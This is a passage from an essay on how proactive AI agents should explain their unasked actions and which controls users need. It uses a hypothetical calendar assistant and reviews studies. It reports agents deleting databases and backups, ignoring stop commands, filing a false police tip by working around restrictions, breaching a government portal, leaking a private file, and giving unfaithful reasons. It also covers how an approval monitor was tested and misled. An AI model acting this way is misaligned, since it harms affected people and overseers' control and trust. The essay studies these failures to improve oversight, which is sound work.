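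None of these studies followed all three outcomes for the same unasked actions while varying the explanation. Researchers could do this by installing a calendar assistant for participants and randomly assigning them to different styles of explanation. With participants' consent, they could plant harmless errors, such as moving a practice meeting to the wrong day, and include a few actions that exceed the assistant's permission but turn out well. They could then see whether people who notice a wrong date restrict the assistant differently from people who notice that it acted without permission. The experiment would have to run for several weeks because, in the logs that Oh and colleagues used, one good action after a lapse did not restore trust, and because people need time to stop reading explanations they have come to expect.

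## What control must come with an explanation?

Ruth can narrow her assistant's authority only if it gives her controls for doing so. If it explains every change clearly but gives her no way to stop it from moving client meetings, it will move them again the next time a flight is late, even though she understands why.

*Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026) describes two accidents of this kind. In April 2026 a company founder said that a coding agent had deleted his firm's production database and all its backups in a single call to a cloud provider. A news headline quoted the agent's later explanation, "I violated every principle I was given". Even a frank explanation like this can't restore a deleted database. Two months earlier, an OpenClaw agent had started mass-deleting the email of Summer Yue, who works on AI at Meta, and continued even after she told it to stop. She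 could see what was happening but had no stop command that worked.

Lambert blames the fact that in both cases "the control and the actor live in the same location". An instruction typed to a model is just more input, which the model may not follow and which may drop out of a long conversation. He therefore enforces his own assistant's limits in the harness, the software around the model that carries out its actions. The harness can block a deletion even if the model attempts it. A control in this sense is something that software enforces, not a request for the agent to behave differently.

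### Four explanations and four controls

When users of the messaging agent went from asking why to asking how to make it stop, they wanted to change the specific thing they had just learned about. Different kinds of explanation therefore need different controls.

| What the explanation gives | The control to go with it | What Ruth could do |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger | A rule about when to act | Have the assistant ignore delays until two hours before the meeting |
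| The evidence | A limit on what the agent may read | Bar it from her medical emails |
| A preview | Approval, with the option to edit or refuse | Accept Friday but change ten o'clock to eleven |
| A record of changes | Undo | Put the meeting back on Thursday at three |

When an explanation names what triggered an action, the user needs a way to control that trigger. Ruth learns that the airline's email set off the move, and she knows that this airline often announces delays and then makes up the time. She needs a rule about delays, because a slider marked "less proactive" would also cut off reminders she likes. Rules can have unforeseen effects, so the software could first test a new one on past cases and report: "Over the last three months, this rule would have held back five moves. You reversed four of them." Ruth would then know, before relying on the rule, that it mostly stops moves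 she doesn't want.

Suppose the assistant also explains that it avoided Monday because of an email from Ruth's doctor. She may be happy with Friday and still not want the assistant reading her medical emails. The limit she sets has to stop it from reading them, because if it only stopped mentioning them, she couldn't tell the difference. With this limit, the assistant may propose times that clash with her appointments, and she should learn this when she sets it. She also needs a way to delete what the assistant has already stored, since a limit on future reading doesn't remove it.

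The difficulty with a preview is making sure that the assistant does what Ruth approved. The assistant proposes Friday at ten, she sees the message two hours later, and by then Omar has filled that slot. If she taps "approve" and the assistant books four o'clock instead, it has booked a time she never saw. The software should tie her approval to the time, the guests and the wording in the preview, and ask again if any of them changes.

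A record that reads "Omar: Thursday 3:00 to Friday 10:00, room released" holds what the software needs to restore the calendar entry. The software can't reverse everything, because another team may have taken the room and Omar has already received the new invitation. It should tell Ruth this before she presses "undo", and warn her if the assistant has since put something else into Thursday at three. An agent also must not be able to alter the record of its changes or the earlier versions of what it changed. The agent that destroyed the founder's data could reach the backups, so it destroyed those too.

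An explanation and a control can each work on their own and still cause trouble if they don't match. If Ruth learns what triggered the agent's action but can only undo it, she will have to undo the same mistake after every late flight. If she can only set a rule, she can prevent next month's mistake, but today's will stay in her calendar.

### Does control help where explanation does not?

Min Kyung Lee and colleagues tested explanation and control separately in a 2019 laboratory study, in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods among their members. Explaining the algorithm's standards of fairness did not by itself make people consider the result fairer. Explaining the outcome had mixed effects and sometimes lowered their opinion of it. Letting the group adjust the division consistently improved perceived fairness, partly because people could account for circumstances the algorithm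 knew nothing about. The groups had asked for a division, and the study measured how fair people thought it was, so it supports only part of the case for control over unasked actions. But explaining an unasked action could also have mixed effects, since a clear explanation may show Ruth exactly what she dislikes and can't change.

People may want a say even when the agent has guessed correctly. In a South Korean experiment, six people each spent about two and a half hours in a studio flat with a voice assistant that could control the television, lights, blinds and music. Unknown to them, a second participant in a control room watched through four cameras and typed the assistant's lines, so those lines reflected a human understanding of the situation. The assistant started about 30 exchanges per visit and always asked before operating anything.

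All six people wanted the assistant to ask before acting, however obvious the right action seemed. One was playing the guitar over background music when the assistant offered to turn the music down. He called the offer "exactly what I wanted" but would have objected if the assistant had lowered the volume without asking. Another accepted an offer to stop her music when she put on a film. She still wanted to be asked, because on rare occasions she might want both, and turning the music back on would be annoying.

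This counts against the idea that an agent can freely do anything that is easy to reverse. However, a spoken question is a small interruption to someone relaxing at home, and a much bigger one to Ruth in the middle of a presentation. The researchers had also told the design students playing the assistant to respect the user's agency, so it is unsurprising that they always asked. Nobody found 30 exchanges annoying, but the trial lasted only an afternoon.

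More surprisingly, people who turned down an offer often liked it and wanted to hear it again another day. One person left the television on when the assistant offered to switch it off, but said later that she might accept next time. An agent that treated each refusal as permanent would soon stop offering things its user wants, so users should be able to answer "not now" or "never".

To study when people should be involved in an agent's work, Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju had 248 people carry out six everyday tasks in 2025, such as booking a flight, with an agent that first made a plan and then executed it step by step. They varied whether people took part in the planning and in the execution. The agents worked well when the plan was good and people were involved in the execution where necessary. But people easily misplaced their trust in plans that merely looked plausible.

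For Ruth, this means that approving a plan isn't enough when one of its steps is risky. "Rearrange Thursday around the late flight" and "move Omar to Friday" both sound sensible. But if she knows two Omars, a mix-up may appear only when the assistant fills in the address on the invitation, so a second approval would help at that point.

### Controls that only feel like controls

People are poor judges of whether a control works. In 2018, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues gave people settings for a social media feed. Some of the settings worked, and others behaved randomly. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed was not what they expected, they often blamed themselves, even if the settings were random.

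The settings of a proactive agent are at least as hard to check. If Ruth stops the agent from moving client meetings and none moves for a month, the setting may have worked, or no flight may have clashed with a client meeting. Without an explanation of the control itself, she may be relying on a placebo. Software can provide one by recording what the setting prevented, as SpotMe does, and telling her, for example, "This setting prevented two moves in October."

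Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the feeling of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. They can ask people how much control they felt, but the answers depend partly on what people think they ought to have felt. So they also use an indirect measure called intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they really are.

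Patrick Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras described the effect in 2002. Participants watched a fast clock hand and pressed a key whenever they liked, and a tone followed 250 milliseconds later. They reported where the hand had been at the key press or at the tone. The researchers compared these reports with trials in which the press or the tone occurred alone. When the press caused the tone, people perceived the press 15 milliseconds later than when it occurred alone, and the tone 46 milliseconds earlier:

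perceived interval = 250 − 15 − 46 = 189 milliseconds

When the researchers instead made the finger twitch by stimulating the brain magnetically, the shifts went the other way. People perceived the movement 27 milliseconds earlier and the tone 31 milliseconds later:

perceived interval = 250 + 27 + 31 = 308 milliseconds

In 2012, Bruno Berberian and colleagues used the measure in a more realistic task. Participants supervised a simulated aircraft under different autopilot settings and estimated the time between an action and its result. As the autopilot did more of the work, their estimates grew longer, which means the binding weakened, and they reported feeling less in control.

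A possible remedy is to show people what the system will do next. Kevin Le Goff and colleagues tested this in two experiments with an aircraft supervision task, published in 2018. When messages told people what the system would do next, they accepted it more readily, felt more in control and performed better. This supports giving previews, but the comparison was with automation without messages, so it doesn't show that people felt as much in control as they would have flying the aircraft themselves. Stange and Kopp's robot had the opposite effect, perhaps because people didn't want what it was about to do.

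There are two reasons for caution in applying this work to Ruth's calendar. First, researchers disagree about what binding measures. Marc Buehner found in 2012 that binding also occurs when a machine causes the effect, and argued that people bind causes to their effects whether or not anyone intended them. Second, a message about the next step can raise the feeling of control without adding any control. If Ruth reads "Moving Omar to Friday" and has no way to object, her stronger sense of agency would be mistaken. Designers should therefore check that previews let people change more outcomes, as well as asking how much control they feel they have.

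### Dots and a rival

OpenAI released dots, its always-on agents, on 29 September 2026. *Introducing dots* (OpenAI, 2026) assures users in a heading, "You're always in control". A dot has its own cloud computer and works in the apps that its user connects. When the user isn't working with it, it uses read-only tools to look through those apps for ways to help. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) notes that OpenAI calls this proactive research. *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) reports that dots can also run scheduled checks between conversations.

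According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, users choose what a dot can do on its own, review its work, and can pause it at any time. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes "Custom Rules", which let users state their preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts. Keverenge reported at the launch that sensitive actions need the user's approval.

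An example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published on 2 December, combines these levels. A dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The first two steps only gather information, and the third commits the user to something. In another example, closer to Ruth's, a dot spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps "rearrange shifts". That could mean suggesting new shifts, which requires approval, or changing them, which also requires a way to undo the change.

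The read-only limit addresses unwanted changes but not unwanted reading. The dot can't move or delete the email from Ruth's doctor, but it may still read it. In *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, Privacy International questioned the same assurance of control when OpenAI made it for an earlier ChatGPT agent. The organisation asked what permissions an agent needs to look through someone's calendar and email, and what happens to data belonging to the user's family or employer. Users can address part of this concern by choosing which apps to connect, but Ruth can't protect her medical emails that way without also cutting the assistant off from her airline's emails.

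In *OpenAI’s Dots*, a review from launch week, Voorhees found that his dot began with hardly any access and requested more as tasks required it. The requests felt natural, and he was comfortable expanding what it could do. He was less happy with its single, ever-longer conversation, because he could not search it for something the dot had given him earlier that day. This makes the record less useful for control, since users need to find a mistake before they can correct it. Karo (2026), in *OpenAI Dots Might Be the Biggest Deal for AI Beginners*, complained in late October that dots hide their reasoning, which may keep beginners from learning how they work.

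*Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that in December OpenAI announced an activity view in which users can monitor, stop or redirect what their dots are doing in the background. This helps with work in progress, but users also need a way to undo finished work. Ortiz, until then a sceptic about agents, set up a dot on a whim and was amazed by the observations it began to send her without further input. Such easy setup is attractive, but it means a dot can be at work before its user has thought about any rules.

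Reynar's company, this+that, sells a rival called DoBox, which turns the messages a business receives into tasks. Suppose a software vendor emails an office manager to say that a contract will renew on 1 November instead of 1 December. Reynar expects that the manager's dot may well detect the change but will alert only the manager. In the design Reynar describes, the software proposes a task and a new date in the company's shared records, each linked to the vendor's email, and whoever works most closely with the vendor confirms them.

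This shows the preview and its evidence together when someone is asked to approve the update, so that person can check the date immediately. It also gives the decision to the person best placed to spot a mistake, who may not be the one whose inbox the agent was reading. With a personal dot, these are normally the same person. Reynar is promoting a product and offers no measurements, so it is unclear whether people confirm these updates more carefully than they would a dot's.

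### When approval becomes a habit

All these designs rely on people reading what they approve. By default, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can work freely only inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and must ask the user before it does anything outside. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 720 would have interrupted the user.

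Almost all of the 720 requests were harmless. A second agent, reviewing them in the user's place, approved 713 and denied seven. A person who spent 15 seconds on each would have needed three hours to make the same seven refusals. Few people keep reading under those conditions. Trębacz and colleagues found that users approved commands they didn't fully understand, switched to a mode with no enforced limits, or wrote rules that were far too broad. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python". Since a Python program can do almost anything, such a rule removes most of the protection. Ruth would do much the same if she got tired of approving meeting moves and allowed "all calendar changes", which would include deleting the calendar.

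The reviewing agent, called Auto-review, sharply reduces interruptions. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven denials, so only three actions in 10,000 led to a question for the user. Each of those three is therefore much more likely to deserve attention than one of the original 720.

This makes the reviewer's mistakes matter more, because nobody is looking at what it approves. Trębacz and colleagues tested it on invented cases. It denied 99.3% of those in which hostile text was meant to make Codex run dangerous code or leak data, and 90.3% of those in which Codex was overeager, for example by weakening security or doing something irreversible that the user had not intended. The overeager cases are more like bad proactive actions, and the reviewer let about one in ten of them through. Testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer, and it never examines what happens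 inside the sandbox.

These figures come from programming tasks that people had requested. When an agent chooses its own tasks, a reviewer has less to check its actions against, since Auto-review compares each action partly with what the user asked for. Ruth made no request about her late flight, so a reviewer would have to compare the move with her standing rules, and the quality of its review would depend on how clear those rules are.

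Automatic review also produces denials that need explaining. When Auto-review denies an action, it gives Codex the reason, and Codex may then continue another way without the user learning that it had tried something unsafe. The action log should include these denials so that a user who sees several of the same kind can tighten a rule or remove access.

### Letting autonomy grow

Another reply to approval fatigue is that an agent should ask about everything at first and earn more freedom through good conduct, an idea that also appears in proposals for agents at work. Voorhees's dot instead gained access as its tasks required it, which he liked. But an assistant's need for access to Ruth's client list isn't evidence that it will use the list well.

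A clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. If an agent gets a fraction *e* of its actions wrong, the chance that *n* actions in a row are all correct is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

An assistant that gets one move in ten wrong has a 12% chance of making 20 correct moves in a row. One that gets one in a hundred wrong has just under a 5% chance of making 300 in a row, so Ruth would need to see about 300 correct moves in a row to have good evidence that her assistant is wrong less often. She might see that many moves of internal meetings in a couple of years, but if the assistant moves one client meeting a month, it would take 25 years.

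The record also has to consist of actions that someone checked, not just ones that nobody reversed. If the developer replaces the underlying model, the earlier part of the record comes from a different system.

Earned autonomy therefore suits frequent actions whose mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice. For rare and serious actions, Ruth is better protected if the assistant needs her approval and has narrow limits, such as a maximum price for a replacement ticket. Even for frequent actions, the assistant should use a good record only to propose more freedom, because the record isn't permission. After two months it might write, "I've suggested 40 moves of internal meetings. You approved 37 and changed the time of three. Should I stop asking about these?" Ruth can look at those three before she answers. If she says yes and the assistant later mishandles an internal meeting, she should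 be able to make it ask about such meetings again without taking away its other freedoms.

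## What explanation is owed to people other than the user?

Only Ruth has the controls described so far. If her assistant moves Thursday's meeting, she can undo the change or tighten a rule, but Omar only gets a new invitation. If she had requested the move, she could tell him why. When the assistant acts unasked, she may first hear of the change from him.

Early users of always-on assistants have already had this problem. In *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, Vogel (2026) recounts that an assistant called Instinct emailed someone on behalf of the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton without consulting her. Stanton described the email as innocuous, but unless it was labeled, its recipient couldn't tell that she had neither written nor approved it.

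### What different people need to know

An agent's unasked action can affect someone who receives a message from it, a colleague who shares a chat or document with it, or a stranger who has never dealt with the user. Each may need to know, for different reasons, that an AI acted, on whose behalf, why, and whom to contact.

| | Recipient of a message | Colleague in a shared space | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
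| That an AI acted | Ruth may not have seen the message | A comment may not mean that a person has looked at the problem | The message may not come from anyone with real knowledge or a real request |
| For whom | Ruth, though she may not have approved it | One colleague, the whole team or nobody in particular | Perhaps a company the stranger has never heard of |
| Why | Enough to decide how to reply | Enough to decide whether to act on it | Enough to judge what harm it may have done |
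| Whom to contact | Ruth | Whoever manages the agent | A person at the responsible company |

The table is inferred from each person's position, because nearly all the studies described so far questioned users. For example, the messaging agent's owners helped design its explanations, but the friends and relatives who received its replies did not.

Knowing whom an agent acts for doesn't show whether that person authorized the action. Vogel mentions an agent that phoned a bank to file a complaint without authorization. Even if the agent had named the right customer, the bank's staff would have needed to find out whether the customer wanted to complain.

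The contact also has to be a person. If Omar replies to the new invitation and the assistant handles Ruth's inbox, the assistant may answer his objection itself. A better message would be "Ruth's AI assistant moved this meeting because she can't make Thursday. She hasn't seen the change yet. Call her if Friday is a problem." Omar then knows that Ruth hasn't weighed his plans against hers, so he may be more willing to object if he has already bought a train ticket.

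### A proactive agent in the team chat

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) followed what happens when colleagues repeatedly encounter an agent's actions. Google built the agent, Team Agent, for what its paper calls a "large technology company" and embedded it in the chats, documents and bug trackers of more than 20 teams. Over five months, people and the agent exchanged more than 41,000 conversational turns. Team Agent answered requests, but it also, unasked, scheduled meetings, filed bugs, created documents and commented on people's tone.

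The researchers then interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams, choosing them for a mix of favourable and unfavourable views. The interviews therefore show what can go wrong, and sometimes what can go right, but not how often either happens. Team Agent's developers co-wrote the paper, but they saw only anonymized quotes and the final findings.

One participant had stored an unfinished poster in the team's folder. When a colleague asked in the chat how it was going, the participant answered that it was looking good, and Team Agent posted a link to the poster. The agent had access to the file, but the participant had not agreed to show it to anyone. An explanation such as "I shared this because someone asked about it" would have been accurate, but it would have come too late for the participant to stop the agent from sharing the poster.

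One morning, another team found comments across its documents. Team Agent had compared different versions and mistaken changes made over time for contradictions. Each comment sent people a notification, and they stopped work to investigate. One participant said this "stole time away from a lot of developers that morning". The agent also tagged one team's vice president in 16 engineering bugs. Giving the reason for a comment, such as "This date differs from the one in the March draft", would have let a developer dismiss it faster, but not posting it would have saved more time.

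One participant said that emoji reactions from Team Agent misled colleagues into assuming that somebody was dealing with the problem, so they stopped answering requests for help. A reaction that means "I have filed a bug" should look different from one that means only that the agent has processed the message.

### What does the agent know, and who told it?

Participants also lacked a clear mental model of Team Agent. One wanted to understand its details to communicate with it better, but had to work them out alone. Another could tell it to respond less and get the answer "Sure", but had "no idea where that updated in her memory" ("her" is the agent, which the team had given a name and female pronouns). This problem is harder for a team than for a single user, because one colleague's instruction can change what everyone else sees. If Omar tells a shared agent to stop posting reminders, Ruth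 may notice only that the reminders have stopped.

It can also be unclear whose instructions the agent should follow. One participant compared the agent to an intern with nine people "telling them what they should be doing". When an agent acts in a shared space, it may therefore be hard to say whom it acted for, and its explanation should name the person or rule behind the action, or acknowledge that there was neither.

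Team members had signed a consent form, and the agent could send private messages only to people on an approved list. Yet one participant did not remember anyone on the team agreeing to such messages. Qadri and colleagues point out that this safeguard depended on how each team's administrator set up the list and told people about it. An explanation given when an agent joins a team has to reach everyone the agent may contact, including people who join later.

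Some people moved conversations to chats without the agent. One participant described doing this for sensitive discussions about hiring, and another did it to preserve a sense of autonomy. Participants worried that an agent shared between chats might carry information from a group of 20 people into one of 1,500. Others felt watched, particularly after the agent privately criticized people's tone. One speculated that the team was using its chat less, but the researchers did not measure this.

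Better explanations might reduce the fear of leaks if they showed people which chats the agent remembers and where it can use that information. They would help less with someone who objects to the agent being present at all. That person needs a space without the agent, or a control such as the #NoAgent tag, which kept Team Agent from reading a particular message or document.

Team Agent also helped. In one case it found a design document that had got lost in the chat after its author posted it a month earlier, and the author's technical lead approved it. Several participants wanted an agent that would speak up more. They often complained that it had started with more freedom than it had shown it could handle. "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space," said one, who might have accepted more initiative from an agent that had earned it. Another compared it to a junior employee,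 who starts with easy tasks and gains responsibility by doing them well. Some teams created such a trial period by limiting the agent to low-stakes work in their own chats, where they could correct its mistakes.

One participant noticed a weakness in the comparison with a junior employee. People who are very good at one part of a job are seldom terrible at another, but the agent could be excellent at debugging and still "get all the social norms wrong". Good bug reports are therefore weak evidence that it knows when to share a poster. The agent should earn autonomy separately for each kind of action. Colleagues' complaints should count as well as the user's approval, since the person who set up the agent might have been pleased with its thorough comments if nobody had mentioned the lost morning.

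### When did the people affected find out?

Colleagues can at least see an agent's name in the chat. Two incidents in 2026 affected organizations that had no such connection to the agent. In both, a developer was training or testing a model, and the model made a choice nobody had asked for while carrying out a task. Neither incident involved a consumer assistant, but both show how long an affected person can go without any explanation.

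On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that the model posed as someone with knowledge of the case. The police learned of this only when Anthropic notified them on 7 October. They found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

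Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers several incidents. It leaves out the names of the organizations involved and limits detail, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. This describes a general pattern, but the police also needed a local explanation of which tip was false, how it got there, and whether any investigator had used it.

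The other incident took place in Australia on 19 June, local time, when an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending breached a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally after reviewing billions of runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later in a daily check of that inbox.

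In the email, OpenAI described what its model had reached and reported no evidence that it had accessed patients' records or personal information. The company also offered a briefing and supporting evidence. This was useful, but OpenAI presented it as a "security vulnerability", and the agency's staff began by checking whether the vulnerability was real. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

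| | Philadelphia police | Services Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the action | 18 July | 19 June |
| Developer notified the organization | 7 October, 81 days later | 10 September, 83 days later |
| Who made it public | The police and Anthropic, in October | The prime minister, in September |

In the Australian case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to identify the breach and could not have explained it before then. Better monitoring could shorten that period. For at least another 29 days, the company knew about the breach without telling the agency, which is a failure of notification. Hashim (2026), in *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI’s Australia incident*, considers the late disclosure more troubling than the breach. That view is reasonable because the agency couldn't check OpenAI's reassurance about patients' records, or repair the portal, until it knew about the breach.

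Australians heard of the breach from their prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who disclosed it during a visit to the United Nations (Xinhua, *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system*, 2026). OpenAI then published its own account on 28 September, apologizing for both the unauthorized access and its response (*How we will do better for Australia*, 2026). The company acknowledged that it should have notified the government promptly (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026). On 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, and OpenAI again conceded that it had mishandled the breach (The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, 2026).

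Such delays are common among known incidents. Vogel cites a public record of 59 incidents involving agents, kept by the security firm Manifold, in which the median time to discovery was 70 days. The true median may be longer, since the record excludes undiscovered incidents. An affected organization shouldn't have to wait for a full investigation before being told. A first notice can identify the action, its date and a contact, and the reason can follow later.

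### What the law requires

European Union law gives some affected people a right to an explanation. This right depends on how serious the effect is, how far the decision was automated, and what kind of system produced it, regardless of whether a user requested the agent's action.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Organizations may make such decisions only in certain cases, such as when the person explicitly consents, and usually have to let the person contest the result. Article 15 lets people ask an organization what personal data it holds about them. Where Article 22 applies, they can also obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved".

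On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the EU Court of Justice explained what the GDPR means by "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. The court held that she was entitled to learn, in an intelligible form, which of her personal data the assessment had used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how much different data would have changed the result.

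Suppose Omar applies for a job and the employer's agent rejects him unasked, before any recruiter sees his application. The rejection would probably count as a significant effect, so the employer would have to tell him, for example, that the agent had relied on his years of experience, and perhaps that two more years would have put him through. Having a recruiter click "approve" on every rejection might not avoid this duty. In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the court treated a credit score as itself an automated decision when a lender drew strongly on it.

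Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers AI systems that interact directly with people. Providers must design these systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The article's main duties have applied since 2 August 2026. It arguably applies if Ruth's assistant negotiates a new time with Omar over several messages, but a bare calendar invitation less clearly counts as interaction. Even if the article applies, Omar would learn only that he was dealing with an AI, not why it had moved the meeting.

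Article 86 goes further by letting people obtain a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision, and of the decision's main elements, from the organization that used the system. It covers decisions based on most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, but no other uses. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for the listed systems to 2 December 2027, so the article will probably have little practical effect before then.

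| Provision | When it applies | What the person can learn |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A solely automated decision has a significant effect | The logic, as it applied to their data |
| AI Act, Article 50 | An AI interacts directly with them | That it is an AI |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A listed high-risk system contributed to a decision with a significant effect | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision |

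Many everyday actions fall outside all of these rights. An agent may archive a friend's email so that it goes unanswered, give up a meeting room that another team member was counting on, or move an entry in a shared calendar. These actions don't normally have a significant effect in the legal sense or involve a conversation with the person affected. Omar can still ask his employer or Ruth's for a copy of any data it holds about him, but the copy may not tell him why the meeting moved. The GDPR also exempts individuals' purely personal activities, so a friend whose dinner the assistant cancels has no claim against Ruth under it, although the company behind the assistant may have its own duties.

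For such actions, people depend on a product's design, an employer's rules and ordinary courtesy. Qadri and colleagues recommend visible markers on actions that an AI started, simple ways to reverse them, and a clear chain of responsibility. An employer could adopt all of these without waiting for a law.

### Reasons that reveal too much

A fuller explanation for Omar can harm Ruth. Suppose the assistant moves Thursday's meeting because Ruth has a job interview with a competitor. The explanation "Ruth has an interview at three" would be true and would satisfy Omar completely, but it could do her serious harm. Vogel observes that an intimate disclosure can't be taken back, though a mistaken purchase may be refundable.

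Omar rarely needs the private fact. To answer the invitation, he needs to know whether Thursday is impossible or just inconvenient, what other times would work, and whether Ruth has seen the change. The assistant can tell him this without mentioning the interview: "Ruth can't make Thursday at three. Friday at ten and Monday at two are both free." It should not invent a dentist's appointment, because Omar might ask Ruth about it, and a false reason would mislead him about how far to trust the assistant's messages.

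Withholding a reason can be revealing too. Suppose one in five of the moves the assistant makes has a private cause. If it explains all the others and goes quiet only about those, colleagues will soon learn what the silence means. If it also withholds the reason for half of the ordinary moves, the chance that an unexplained move is private becomes

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33

If the agent never gives a reason, the chance stays at 0.2, and colleagues learn nothing from the silence. The simplest policy is therefore to use the same general wording for every routine move and add details only when Ruth has approved them. Colleagues may still notice a pattern, such as a meeting that moves every second Tuesday afternoon.

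Team Agent's developers tried a stricter solution, keeping one-on-one conversations out of what the agent could use in group chats so that it couldn't repeat a confidence there. Some participants found this made the agent less useful. One compared it with a good programme manager, whom people tell things in private so that the manager can act on them without telling the team. An agent could do this only if its software separated permission to use information from permission to disclose it. Participants doubted that fixed rules could capture the difference, since even engineers sometimes disagreed about what they could share.

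The assistant should also tell Ruth whatever it tells Omar, in the same words. Otherwise he may mention the message to her, and she may contradict it or reveal the interview while trying to explain a change she hasn't heard about. If she knows what it told him, she can decide whether to add anything.

Sometimes the affected person has a stronger claim to an explanation. If the move made Omar lose a client, "Ruth was unavailable" may not be enough for him to seek a remedy. In C-203/22, the court held that when an explanation would expose trade secrets or another person's data, the organization must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. An employer could handle serious complaints about its agents similarly, by letting someone other than Ruth or Omar examine the full record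 and tell Omar whether the reason was genuine.

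## Can the agent's own account be believed?

Anyone who examines the full record for Omar will find the assistant's own account of the move in it, and must decide how far to believe that account. Ruth has the same problem, and it is worse when she didn't request the action. If she asks for Omar's meeting to move to Friday, she can compare her calendar with her request, whatever the assistant tells her. If the assistant moves the meeting unasked, she has no request to compare the result with, and she may have been on a plane at the time. The assistant's message may be the only account she sees, and it affects where she looks. If it mentions two moved meetings and leaves out a third, she has no reason to check the third.

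### The log, the inputs and the stated reason

Three kinds of evidence can help Ruth. The action log, made by the software around the model, records what the agent did and when. The input record contains the information the agent had when it decided, such as emails, calendar entries and Ruth's rules. The stated reason is text that the model wrote about its own action.

Suppose the assistant moves the meeting at noon and writes, "Your flight now lands at 3:30, so I moved Omar to Friday at ten. I checked that you weren't planning to phone in."

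| Ruth's question | Action log | Input record | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed, and when? | The new time, the invitation and the released room | No answer | May leave out the room |
| Did it have the airline's email? | Shows that it opened her inbox | Contains the email, if the model received it | Suggests so, but is not proof |
| Did it check whether she would phone in? | Shows whether it searched her notes | Contains whatever the search found | Asserts that it did |
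| Why did it move the meeting? | No answer | Contains many possible reasons | The only direct answer, and the hardest to verify |

The log is the best evidence of what happened, but it can have gaps. "Invitation sent" may mean only that the mail server accepted the message, which could still land in Omar's spam folder. If the assistant made its changes by running a program, the log might show only that the program ran, not which six calendar entries it altered.

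The input record can mislead by containing too much. If the model's input at noon included 40 emails, any of them could have influenced it, but most of them probably didn't. The record must also show what reached the model, which can be less than what Ruth has told it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, notes that ChatGPT truncates long conversations, favouring the newest messages, and that users may not know which parts the model can still see. If Ruth's rule about client meetings was cut this way and the model then made a mistake, an accurate input record would reveal the cause. The model could not have explained the mistake because it no longer had the rule.

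A stated reason usually sounds plausible, because the model writes it with the same emails at hand and can pick a reason that fits them. People do something similar. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose between four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right, but when asked about position, nearly all denied that it had affected them.

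### Testing whether a reason is faithful

A faithful explanation names the factors that produced the action. An explanation can fail to do this even if every statement in it is true. Ruth's flight may be late, and that may be a good reason to move a meeting, but the assistant may have moved it for a different reason.

To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers change one input, run the agent again, and check whether the action changes and whether the stated reason mentions that input. Suppose the input record also contains a message from Omar saying that he would prefer Friday, and the assistant's explanation doesn't mention the message. Testers run the decision 20 times under each of four conditions, using a copy of Ruth's calendar so that the real Omar receives nothing. The results here are invented.

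| What the assistant receives | Runs in which it moves the meeting |
|---|---|
| The airline's email and Omar's message | 18 of 20 |
| Omar's message only | 17 of 20 |
| The airline's email only | 4 of 20 |
| Neither | 0 of 20 |

The assistant moves the meeting almost as often without the airline's email as with it, but rarely does so without Omar's message. Its explanation is therefore unfaithful. It will lead Ruth to expect her meetings to stay put when her flights are on time, and she will then find that another has moved because a colleague mentioned a preference.

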